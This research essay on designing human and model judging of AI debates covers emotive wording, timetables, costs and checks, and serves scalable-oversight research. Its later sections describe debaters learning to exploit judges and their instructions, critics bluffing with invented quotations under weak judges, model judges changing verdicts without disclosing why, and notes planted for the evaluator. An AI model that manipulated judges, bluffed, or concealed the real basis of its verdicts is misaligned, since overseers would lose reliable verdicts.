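Several recent experiments have used human judges of AI debates, but none tested any of the four checks. Their procedures are still a good starting point for a designer because they show how to pace a judge, how long judging takes and how much it costs.

### Instructions and pacing in recent experiments

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds. After each round, the judge had to write at least 50 characters of feedback,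 which could include questions. Finally, the judge gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written reason. The whole task took about 11 minutes.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it, across 448 debates. When judges heard from a single AI adviser, who argued for the wrong answer about half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of debate, because the researchers picked 51 of the 68 people to judge debates, partly because their earlier work with the adviser was thoughtful. The debaters also gave judges little to be angry about. Two language models classified the arguments and rarely found appeals to empathy or personal stories.

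Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave judges less to do. The screen showed "Please read the debate carefully" above three rounds of speeches, each about 100 words long. Judges chose between two statements about science or technology. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or just lost interest in researching them. Judges rated their confidence before and after reading. Among the 92 judges who answered the same question both times, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

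The researchers also sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. A simple majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised this to 65.3%, or two more groups. Individually, 61.3% of all judges were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But a debate about supersonic aircraft is unlikely to outrage anyone, and an angry judge may be confident for a bad reason. If votes count in proportion to confidence, one furious judge at 95 would outvote two calm ones at 45.

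*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing guided deliberation, although its participants checked one AI answer at a time instead of judging a debate. The 106 freelancers answered 48 hard questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. One group also received a list of AI-written suggestions for what to look into. The suggestions did not help, as that group got 73% right and the other group got 74%. Participants would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer.

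After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for questions the AI got wrong and thought only 39% would have led a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the suggestions also gave people more to think about and led them to follow the list mechanically. A debate judge who uses a delay to look for support for a first impression could likewise become more confident without becoming more accurate.

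Liu and colleagues controlled the pace most strictly. Judges had to keep each speech on the screen for a minimum time and mark it as read before the next one appeared, but rhetorical devices still influenced their verdicts. The judges' explanations suggest that the time would be better spent looking for physical evidence. Those who focused on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. However, careful people may both notice physical evidence and judge well, so telling everyone else to look for it might help less than this gap suggests.

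### A 25-minute timetable

Liu and colleagues expected their whole task to take 15 minutes and paid $4.50 for it, or 30 cents a minute. The timetable below allows 15 minutes for the ordinary parts of judging the hospital debate and puts the checks in the ten minutes between the last speech and the vote, so they also serve as the forced delay. In the last column, "supported" means there is direct evidence from AI debates, "plausible" means the evidence is indirect or comes from other tasks, and "speculative" means there is little evidence from any source that verdicts improve.

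| Minutes | Step | Extra pay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | First belief | None | Supported, as a measurement |
| 1 to 13 | Six speeches at a controlled pace | None | Plausible |
| 13 to 13½ | Accuracy reminder | $0.15 | Plausible |
| 13½ to 17 | Short guided wait | $1.05 | Plausible |
| 17 to 19 | Observer question | $0.60 | Speculative |
| 19 to 23 | Cost-benefit worksheet | $1.20 | Speculative |
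| 23 to 25 | Verdict, confidence and reason | None | Supported, for confidence |

A judge called Maria would see these instructions, one screen at a time:

1. "Should the hospital pay for Johnny's liver transplant or for the infection-control programme? Move the slider towards the answer you think is right. You can change your mind later."
2. "Read one speech at a time. The button for the next speech appears after 45 seconds, but take as long as you need."
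3. "Decide which answer has the better support. A debater you dislike may still be right."
4. "The speeches are now hidden, but you can reopen any passage. Which disputed fact matters most to the answer? Write down the best evidence against each debater's version of it."
5. "What does Maria feel about each debater, and which words or facts caused it? Would they still matter if the debater had put them calmly?"
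6. "Would either choice break a duty that no benefit could justify? If so, name it, and say whether the other choice would break it too. Then fill in the table for both choices: deaths prevented according to each debater, other duties, reasons to doubt the figures and, last, the cost."
7. "Which debater's answer has the better support? How likely is it, from 50% to 100%, that you chose correctly?"
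8. "What decided it? One sentence is enough."

The slider comes before the debate so that it records Maria's view before anyone has tried to anger her. Asking for a provisional vote after the last speech would be riskier, because she might spend the next ten minutes defending it. Giving an earlier answer doesn't seem to make it too hard for judges to change their minds. About a quarter of Rahman and colleagues' debate judges changed their answers, as did a quarter of the 92 judges in the supersonic-aircraft experiment. But neither experiment had a group that skipped the first question, so some judges may have kept their answers just to be consistent. The slider mainly helps the tester, and a designer can remove it for most judges once testing is over.

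The 45-second minimum is based on speeches of 300 words. Anyone who finished one sooner would be reading at more than 400 words a minute, the cutoff Liu and colleagues used to exclude people from their analysis. The minimum stops judges from skipping speeches but probably does little else.

The accuracy reminder comes straight after the last speech so that Maria knows what the remaining steps are for. On Facebook, the first reminder had an effect over the following hour, so ten minutes should not be too long. Showing the same two sentences again above the voting buttons takes almost no effort.

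In the guided wait, Maria looks for evidence against both sides because Recchia and colleagues' participants were often satisfied once they found nothing that contradicted the AI. She also examines one fact instead of following a long list. This is a shorter version of the hospital judge's ten-minute task, in which she doesn't write down the question or name a fact that would count against each answer. If the debate depends on a complicated trial report, the designer should give her the longer version and cut something else.

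Placing the observer question between the guided wait and the worksheet is mostly a guess. Putting it first might calm Maria before she looks at the evidence, but it might also make her replay the word "monstrous" with nothing else to think about. After the wait, she has some evidence to compare with her feelings. The question also prepares her for the worksheet, where she can enter the manager's bribe as a reason to doubt the infection figures.

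The worksheet comes last because it depends on facts from the earlier steps and is the step most likely to offend. By then, Maria has had several minutes away from the speeches, and the table still puts money last.

The software asks Maria for a reason after she votes, because expecting to justify her verdict could push her towards saving Johnny. Regular judges will soon learn to expect the question, so the software could ask it in one debate in five, chosen at random. The confidence scale starts at 50% because anyone who thinks they are probably wrong should vote the other way. This minimum also means that one angry judge can at most tie with two others who disagree, if the designer weights votes by confidence.

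A designer who has to shorten the timetable should drop the observer question first. It is the only step aimed directly at anger, but nobody has shown that calmer judges give better verdicts, and the question could make anger last longer. If the debate is purely factual, such as one about how many infections the programme would prevent, the worksheet should go next. If the debate is about what the hospital should do, the guided wait should go before the worksheet, because the worksheet is the only step that helps judges compare the two choices. Dropping the reminder and the confidence rating would save almost no time.

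### What ten more minutes cost

At 30 cents a minute, the ten minutes of checks add $3 to each verdict, raising its cost from $4.50 to $7.50. A budget of $9,000 then pays for 1,200 verdicts instead of 2,000. Recruitment fees raise the cost with or without the checks. For their screening survey, Rahman and colleagues paid $1,480 to participants and $493 to the recruitment platform. At that rate, $9,000 in pay would cost about $12,000 with fees included.

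Whether the checks are worth losing 800 verdicts depends on what kind of mistakes the judges make. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about the mathematics of debate, points out that extra verdicts help with random errors but not systematic ones.

For $22.50, a designer can have five judges vote without the checks or three with them. The table shows how often each panel's majority would be right if the checks had no effect and the judges made their mistakes independently.

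| Each judge's chance of being right | Majority of five, no checks | Majority of three, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 76% | 72% |
| 45% | 41% | 43% |

In the first row, the judges make mistakes but lean towards the truth, and the two extra judges are worth about five points of accuracy. To make up for losing them, the checks would have to raise each judge's accuracy from 65% to 68.5%. (A majority of three is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, where *p* is each judge's chance of being right, and 68.5% gives the same 76%.)

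The second row could describe a debate in which Johnny's case has turned most judges against the better answer. Five judges do worse than three, and three do worse than one, because adding judges who share the bias makes a wrong majority more likely. If the checks raised each judge's chance of being right from 45% to 55%, the majority of three would be right 57% of the time. Adding judges without reducing the bias could not achieve that.

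The same reasoning applies to the full $9,000. Suppose the tester wants to know what share of judges favour the transplant debater on the merits, and outrage adds 8.6 percentage points to that share. Liu and colleagues measured a shift of that size for other kinds of manipulation.

1. With 2,000 verdicts and a roughly even split, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 2,000), or about 1.1 points. With 1,200 verdicts, it is about 1.4 points.
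2. Bias and random error combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Without the checks, the total is √(8.6² + 1.1²), or about 8.7 points.
3. With 1,200 verdicts, the total stays the same if the bias falls by about 0.05 points. Any larger reduction makes the smaller sample more accurate.
4. If the original bias were below about 0.9 points, even removing it completely would not make up for the lost verdicts.

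These figures strongly favor the checks, but they describe 2,000 people answering one question. A developer training debaters would more likely spread the verdicts over thousands of debates. Losing two-fifths of the verdicts would then mean training on fewer topics, and nobody knows how much that would matter compared with a reduction in bias.

AISI's research agenda leaves this trade-off open, but adds that people should ideally decide both very easy and very hard questions quickly, since more thought changes little in either case. Requiring ten minutes for every debate would therefore waste money, but it is difficult to tell in advance which debates need the time. Quick agreement among judges is a poor guide, because judges who share an outrage also agree quickly.

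A designer could instead use the full timetable for a random sample of debates. Spending a fifth of the $9,000 this way would buy 240 verdicts with the checks, and the rest would buy 1,600 without them. If the two groups favoured the transplant debater equally often, there would be less reason to pay for the checks in every debate. However, a sample this small gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about ten points or more. The designer would often miss even the complete removal of an 8.6-point shift, and so would have to pool results from several rounds.

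### Checklists and feedback in court

Trial judges also have to decide quickly, and legal scholars have suggested ways to slow them down, including more time, written opinions, scripts and checklists. They compare using a good checklist to what a dermatologist does after recognising a growth at a glance, which is to check its features against a list to see whether the first impression was right. Maria's worksheet could work the same way. She will form an impression of the hospital debate whatever the designer does, and she can use the rows to test it.

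Specific rules may help more than a general request to be careful. In experiments with American trial judges, hindsight swayed their estimates of how an appeal would end, but not their rulings on whether the police had probable cause for a search. The law on probable cause contains many specific rules that judges know well, which may have protected them from hindsight bias. Alternatively, judges may think harder about a ruling than about a prediction.

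Liu and colleagues note that checklists and similar aids have made different judges' decisions more alike. They suggest, but did not test, having debate judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. However, a worksheet with a row for Johnny's survival and none for the infection patients would make verdicts both more alike and worse.

Debate judges may also never find out whether they were right. Emergency doctors often send patients to another ward and never hear what happened to them, and trial judges get little feedback because few of their decisions reach an appeal court and the result may arrive years later. Liu and colleagues gave their judges a practice round with immediate feedback, and a designer could continue the feedback by revealing the answer after some debates where it is known. As with bonuses for correct verdicts, the designer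 should choose debates in which the outraged side is often right.

### Separate votes or a discussion

Instead of making one judge wait, a designer could have several judges discuss the debate, but jury research suggests that calmer members may not restrain angry ones. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total, who first gave their own views on punitive damages and then agreed on an award. The juries' awards were systematically higher than their median member's first choice. The researchers call this a severity shift, and think it happened because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

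Debate judges don't award money, so the study's results on punishment ratings are more relevant to them. Schkade and colleagues found that discussion raised jurors' high ratings of how severe the punishment should be and lowered their low ones. Discussing the hospital debate might therefore calm a group that was only mildly annoyed with the programme debater and inflame a group that was already furious. Discussion also made the juries' dollar awards more erratic.

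In a test by Carro and colleagues, judges read a debate, gave an answer, and then talked in small groups in an online chat room for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The topics were unemotional, so the result is little evidence about a severity shift, but it also gives no reason to add the extra time.

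Discussion may still help with other kinds of question. AISI's agenda cites research in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy, and lists its value for rating AI outputs as another open question. But for an outrageous case, it is safer to have judges vote separately and to combine the votes afterwards. This also saves time, because no judge has to wait for the others to arrive.

### Signs that the checks are failing

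Some judges will click through the screens. Viscusi and co-authors report, in a book covering more than 600 mock juries, that jurors tended to ignore the judge's instructions. Debate judges working alone at home have even less reason to follow theirs. The software should record how long each screen stays open and whether the judge reopens any passages. If many judges press the button as soon as it appears, the wait is delaying them without prompting further thought. A simple question about an undisputed fact, such as Johnny's age, can show which judges have read the debate.

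Removing these judges from the data could distort the comparison if a longer timetable makes more people give up or rush. Exclusions may have had this effect in Gainsburg and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for reading too fast or failing a question about the story. The main analysis should therefore include everyone who started.

Boilerplate answers are harder to catch. "Both sides make good points and I will think about it" would pass Rahman and colleagues' 50-character minimum and could describe any debate. One test is to show someone a judge's answers without the debates and ask which debate each answer belongs to. If they can't tell, the judge is probably writing just to fill the boxes. Judges may also paste in text from a chatbot, in which case an unknown AI system's output replaces their own deliberation. Recchia and colleagues told participants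 not to use generative AI, but people working at home can easily ignore such a rule.

Detailed answers aren't proof of careful judgement either. One participant in Recchia and colleagues' study researched every suggestion, found them all useful and wrongly concluded that the AI must be right. The tester should therefore track judges' accuracy in debates with known answers as well as the effort they put into their writing.

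Reminders can lose their effect with repetition. Most debate experiments cannot detect this, because Carro and colleagues' judges and Liu and colleagues' judges saw only one debate each. Rahman and colleagues' judges completed almost nine on average, but a regular judge might do hundreds. To detect the loss, the software could leave out the reminder at random in a tenth of debates. If the reminder makes a difference in judges' first 20 debates but not in their next 200, they have stopped noticing it. New wording or less frequent reminders might help.

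The most serious failure would come from debaters exploiting the checks. A transplant debater might end its last speech with "When you reach the question about duties, remember what this hospital promised Johnny", or say that any outside observer would be appalled by the manager. It could also accuse the programme debater of trying to make the judge angry, so that Maria discounts accurate evidence about Johnny's poor chance of survival. Keeping the instructions secret would not prevent this, because training favours whatever wins. Debaters can learn which phrases work on judges who have just filled in a worksheet, even if the debaters never see it.

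Carro and colleagues describe research in which developers trained debaters using verdicts from a weaker language model. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to win by exploiting flaws in the judge. Human judges would probably not notice such tactics by themselves, since only 30% in Liu and colleagues' experiment correctly identified which side was using a rhetorical device.

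UK AISI warns in its post that people may be wrong about only a small share of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer a debate towards those questions. A timetable that works well in tests on debates written by researchers could therefore fail on debates between trained opponents. UK AISI suggests letting one debater overrule a small, fixed share of the human answers, so that the other side can win only with a case that holds up without those answers. This proposal is still theoretical, and it does not settle which set of questions the share should apply to.

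As a safeguard, the designer can write two versions of the instructions and use only one in training. From time to time, a fresh group of judges would judge the same debates using the other version. Suppose the wrong side initially wins 30% of debates with either version. If, after some months of training, it wins 40% with the training version and still 30% with the other, the debaters have learned to exploit the wording, and the designer should replace it. If it wins 40% with both, new wording is unlikely to help, because the debaters have found a weakness that neither version protects against.

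## Using the same instructions with language-model judges

Language models will judge many debates in place of people. A forced delay does nothing for such a judge, because its verdict depends on the text it receives and some randomness in how it generates an answer. Waiting a day would not change how it treats the hospital debate. The closest substitute for a delay is having the model reason more before its verdict. The other three checks are easier to adapt. Third-person wording can replace self-distancing, an instruction to be accurate can replace the accuracy prompt, and a scoring sheet can replace the cost-benefit worksheet.

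### An angry debater may lose

Emotive wording changes models' verdicts a great deal, but often by turning them against the emotive answer, when a designer would expect it to win them over. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested models on pairs of answers before and after the better answer was rewritten in an angry tone with the same content. GPT-5.6 kept its original verdict in only 9% of cases. It had picked the better answer in 86% of the original pairs, so after the rewrite it was right at most 23% of the time (the 9% it kept plus the 14% it had first got wrong). Fearful and sad rewrites also reversed most verdicts, but a cheerful tone on the worse answer changed only 2%. Two other models checked the rewrites for changes in content, and excluding the rewrites with such changes made almost no difference to the results.

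Some of this may be reasonable, since an angry reply to a user's question is arguably worse even if it is correct. But a debate judge has to decide who is right, and a judge with this habit would have marked James Baldwin down for his anger, as would a judge told to distrust anger.

The size of the effect varies between studies. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), emotional tone changed 17 to 38 of every 100 verdicts, depending on the judge, beyond those expected to change by chance. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports susceptibility to emotional tone of 22.3% for the older GPT-3.5-Turbo and 5.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The difference between the studies could come from which answer carries the emotion, since the cheerful rewrites had so little effect.

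Emotion about the case may affect a judge differently from an angry tone. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional context to moral questions and found that negative emotions generally made seven models rate actions as less acceptable. On one set of questions about justice, the added emotion reversed the models' ranking of a reasonable and an unreasonable claim in up to 20% of cases. People did not show these shifts. Smaller models were more susceptible, which is a concern because the judge in debate training is usually weaker than the debaters.

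The word "monstrous" could therefore lose the transplant debater votes because of its tone, but also win votes by making the infection-control programme look worse. I don't know which effect would be larger. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports a similar result with models as jurors in criminal cases, where a defendant's emotional statements could either help or hurt the defence.

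### More reasoning before the verdict

Reasoning makes model judges more accurate. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 answer pairs, Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 was right 84% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 66% to 84%, although with reasoning it took about two minutes per verdict on a laptop.

But reasoning did little about tone. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 kept its verdict after the better answer became emotional.

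| Tone of the better answer | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 9% | 14% |
| Fearful | 18% | 22% |
| Sad | 21% | 31% |

Each figure comes from about 150 pairs, so the five-point gain for anger could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge on JudgeBench, kept only 9% of its verdicts after an angry rewrite, even with reasoning. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 6.7%, slightly worse than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

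Removing a judge's reasoning can still do a lot of harm. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training on a model's verdicts.) In one experiment, they switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its written answer to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff with invented quotations and words in capitals, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply nearly restored the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge. If a designer can't use a judge that reasons at length, giving the side under attack an extra speech may be a good substitute.

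A designer also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to show what changed its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) inserted irrelevant cues, such as where an answer came from, and models often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue. A model judge might reverse its verdict because of the word "monstrous" but write only about infection rates in its explanation. To detect this, the tester has to compare verdicts on the emotive and neutral versions of the same debate.

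### Third-person wording

It is unclear whether a model has any anger to distance itself from, and the research on third-person wording in models doesn't address this.

The clearest result is about agreement with someone else's opinion. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, along with a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is B", the models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then added a description of the user's expertise, written in either the first person ("I am a professor in computer science, and I believe...") or the third ("A professor of computer science..."). All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. Whether the user was described as a beginner or a professor hardly mattered.

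Designers should keep their own opinions out of the judge's instructions. The software could also introduce each speech with "Debater A argues that", so that the judge is less likely to treat "I believe Johnny must come first" as its user's view. But both debaters would get the same introduction, so this might not change who wins.

Third-person wording has had less consistent results in simulated surveys. Models tend to give more socially approved answers than real people do. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) had three models imitate 5,441 respondents to an American election survey. Asking what "this respondent" would think, and making the wording more neutral in other ways, brought the answers closer to real ones for two of the three models. Most of the gains depended on which of the ten questions the researchers used. Third-person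 wording by itself had a more consistent effect, but only on the smallest model and, by one of two measures, on GPT-4.1-mini.

The study closest to human self-distancing is *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), in which eight models rated emotional situations after either "Imagine you are a person who..." or "Consider a person who...". With the third-person wording, models rated unpleasant situations as less demanding and less aversive. The researchers checked 255 combinations of an emotion and a rating for each model. Four models showed no significant changes, one showed one, two showed ten each and one showed 38. Of these 59 changes, 21 were in ratings of how much effort the situation required, and all 21 ratings were lower in the third person. This is weak evidence that a model would see less unfairness in the hospital's decision, because how much effort a situation requires is a different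 question from whether someone was treated fairly.

A designer could still try the instruction "Consider how a careful judge would decide this debate", since it is easy to add, but I don't expect it to help much.

### Telling the judge to be accurate

General instructions of this kind have done little to improve models' answers. Chapala and colleagues also tried one instruction encouraging analytical reasoning and another encouraging sincerity, and neither systematically made the answers more realistic.

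In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told a model judge to remain objective in debates about moral dilemmas and other subjective questions. When the debaters took turns, the judge still favoured whoever spoke second. The second speaker may have deserved some of those wins, having had an extra chance to reply. The study also did not test a judge without the instruction. The simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* had the opposite problem and tended to keep their early impressions. Varying the speaking order is safer than relying on an instruction to be objective.

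More specific instructions can work, but they can also make a judge overcorrect. Subramanian told every judge to ignore claims about grading, then gave the wrong answer in each pair a note addressed to the evaluator. The note reversed at most 2.3% of correct verdicts by GPT-5.6, Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75% to 88%, apparently because it counted the note against the answer instead of ignoring it.

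That is good when the note is an attempt to cheat. But a judge told to ignore angry language might also count the anger against the debater, which these models already do even without that instruction.

### Removing the word instead of ignoring it

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can disregard something it has read. They gave two models 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, and a blinded version that mentioned neither.

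The table shows how far the answers were, on average, from the model's own blinded answer, measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes". A distance of 1.34 would move a 50% chance of "yes" to about 79% or 21%.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender included, no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Ignore" race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
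| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Blinded version added after the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instructions also reduced some of the models' average favouritism towards particular groups, so a tester who measured only that would have thought they were helping. Adding the blinded version and telling the model to consider nothing else removed the significant differences between groups, but individual answers were still far from the blinded ones.

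Showing each model an answer from a fresh copy of itself, which had read only the blinded version, worked much better. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer. Their final answers were closer to their blinded answers than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

Christian and Mazor found a similar pattern in 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. The models read both sides' accounts and tended to support whichever was labelled "my side". Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic turned it against the user. When it was given a blinded copy's verdicts, it followed those that favoured the user 83% of the time and those that didn't 76% of the time, so some of the bias came back at the last step. A debate designer can avoid this by letting the blinded copy give the final verdict.

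In the hospital debate, this would mean taking out "monstrous" before the judge reads the speech:

1. A separate model rewrites each speech in neutral language, keeping every factual claim, number, quotation and accusation.
2. Two other models compare the rewrite with the original and reject it if the substance has changed.
3. The judge reads only the neutral version and gives the verdict.
4. In a random sample of debates, another copy of the judge reads the original speeches, so that the tester can see how often the wording changes the result.

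"Letting a child die to balance a budget is monstrous" might become "Refusing Johnny's transplant for financial reasons would be seriously wrong." The judge can still assess the moral claim. The bribe also stays in, because "The manager took money from the equipment company" neutrally describes something that ought to count.

The second step matters because rewriting can go wrong. In Subramanian's check, at least 83% of rewrites of most kinds kept the original content, but only 6% of those that added a quotation did. The judge also shouldn't do its own rewriting, because when Christian and Mazor's models could choose what to send to a blinded copy, they often revealed the person's gender. GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender but still left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests.

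Nobody in these studies tried the rewrite on a debate, and debaters in training might learn emotive phrasing that it doesn't remove. I would still test it before any of the instructions, because the judge can't react to words that were removed before it read the debate. The rewrite also protects an honest debater who sounds angry.

### Scoring sheets

A scoring sheet makes small judge models steadier but somewhat less accurate. Subramanian tested one on Kev-4B, a small "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing text. Kev-4B either chose directly between two answers or scored each one separately using yes-or-no questions about points such as correctness and completeness.

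After an angry rewrite, Kev-4B kept 69% of its verdicts with the checklist and 40% without it. But on the original pairs, it was right only 69% of the time with the checklist, compared with 89% when it chose directly. If every changed verdict went against the angry answer, accuracy would fall to poor levels either way, 38% with the checklist and 29% without it.

On other tests, checklists mainly helped the weaker decision models. On one benchmark, they raised the accuracy of four weaker models by 8 to 17 points, while the five strongest models gained almost nothing. Checklists also usually gave some protection against the note to the evaluator. For Jev 1.14, the note reversed 23% of correct verdicts without the checklist and 5% with it. But on DReX-Max, the checklist raised the share of verdicts reversed by a fake system message from 5% to 22%.

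Scoring each side separately works poorly for debate because the speeches reply to one another. The judge in the hospital debate could instead read both sides and then fill in a sheet with one row for each disputed claim. If the judge scores each claim, the scale should be wide to limit ties. When models scored 16 answers on a scale from 1 to 6, between 10 and 15 answers typically tied for first place, compared with two to four on a scale from 1 to 100.

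### Word limits on the debaters

A designer can also restrict what the debaters write. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, which had no word limits, the critic wrote increasingly long speeches and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. They then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised speeches more the further they went over.

The limits steadied training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, whereas without a critic it peaked at 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. But the limits also gave the critic less room to explain subtle errors, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy did not fall.

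This work was all in mathematics, and Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer. In the hospital debate, a tight word limit could help the emotive side, because calling the programme "monstrous" takes one word, while explaining why a trial in a dirtier hospital exaggerates its benefits could take a hundred. The designer could exempt figures and quotations from the trial report, as long as the software checks that they are genuine.

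Asking the debaters to be fair is unlikely to work. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions and attack only serious flaws. Those critics were still rewarded for defeating the solver, so they learned the same nitpicking as critics told to attack. An instruction to avoid inflammatory language would probably also lose its effect if inflammatory language won debates.

These measures are much cheaper to test on models than on people. Detecting a halving of the manipulation effect would take 5,200 verdicts, which would cost $23,400 from people paid $4.50 per verdict. At the price Subramanian reports for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, the same number of JudgeBench verdicts costs about $35, though long debates would cost more. The tester would need many different debates, because asking one model about the same debate thousands of times mostly repeats the same mistake. Each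 debate should appear in three versions, with the angry wording on the correct side, the incorrect side and neither side. The tester would then have to repeat the comparison with people, because a word that makes a human judge more likely to choose a side may make a model less likely to choose it.
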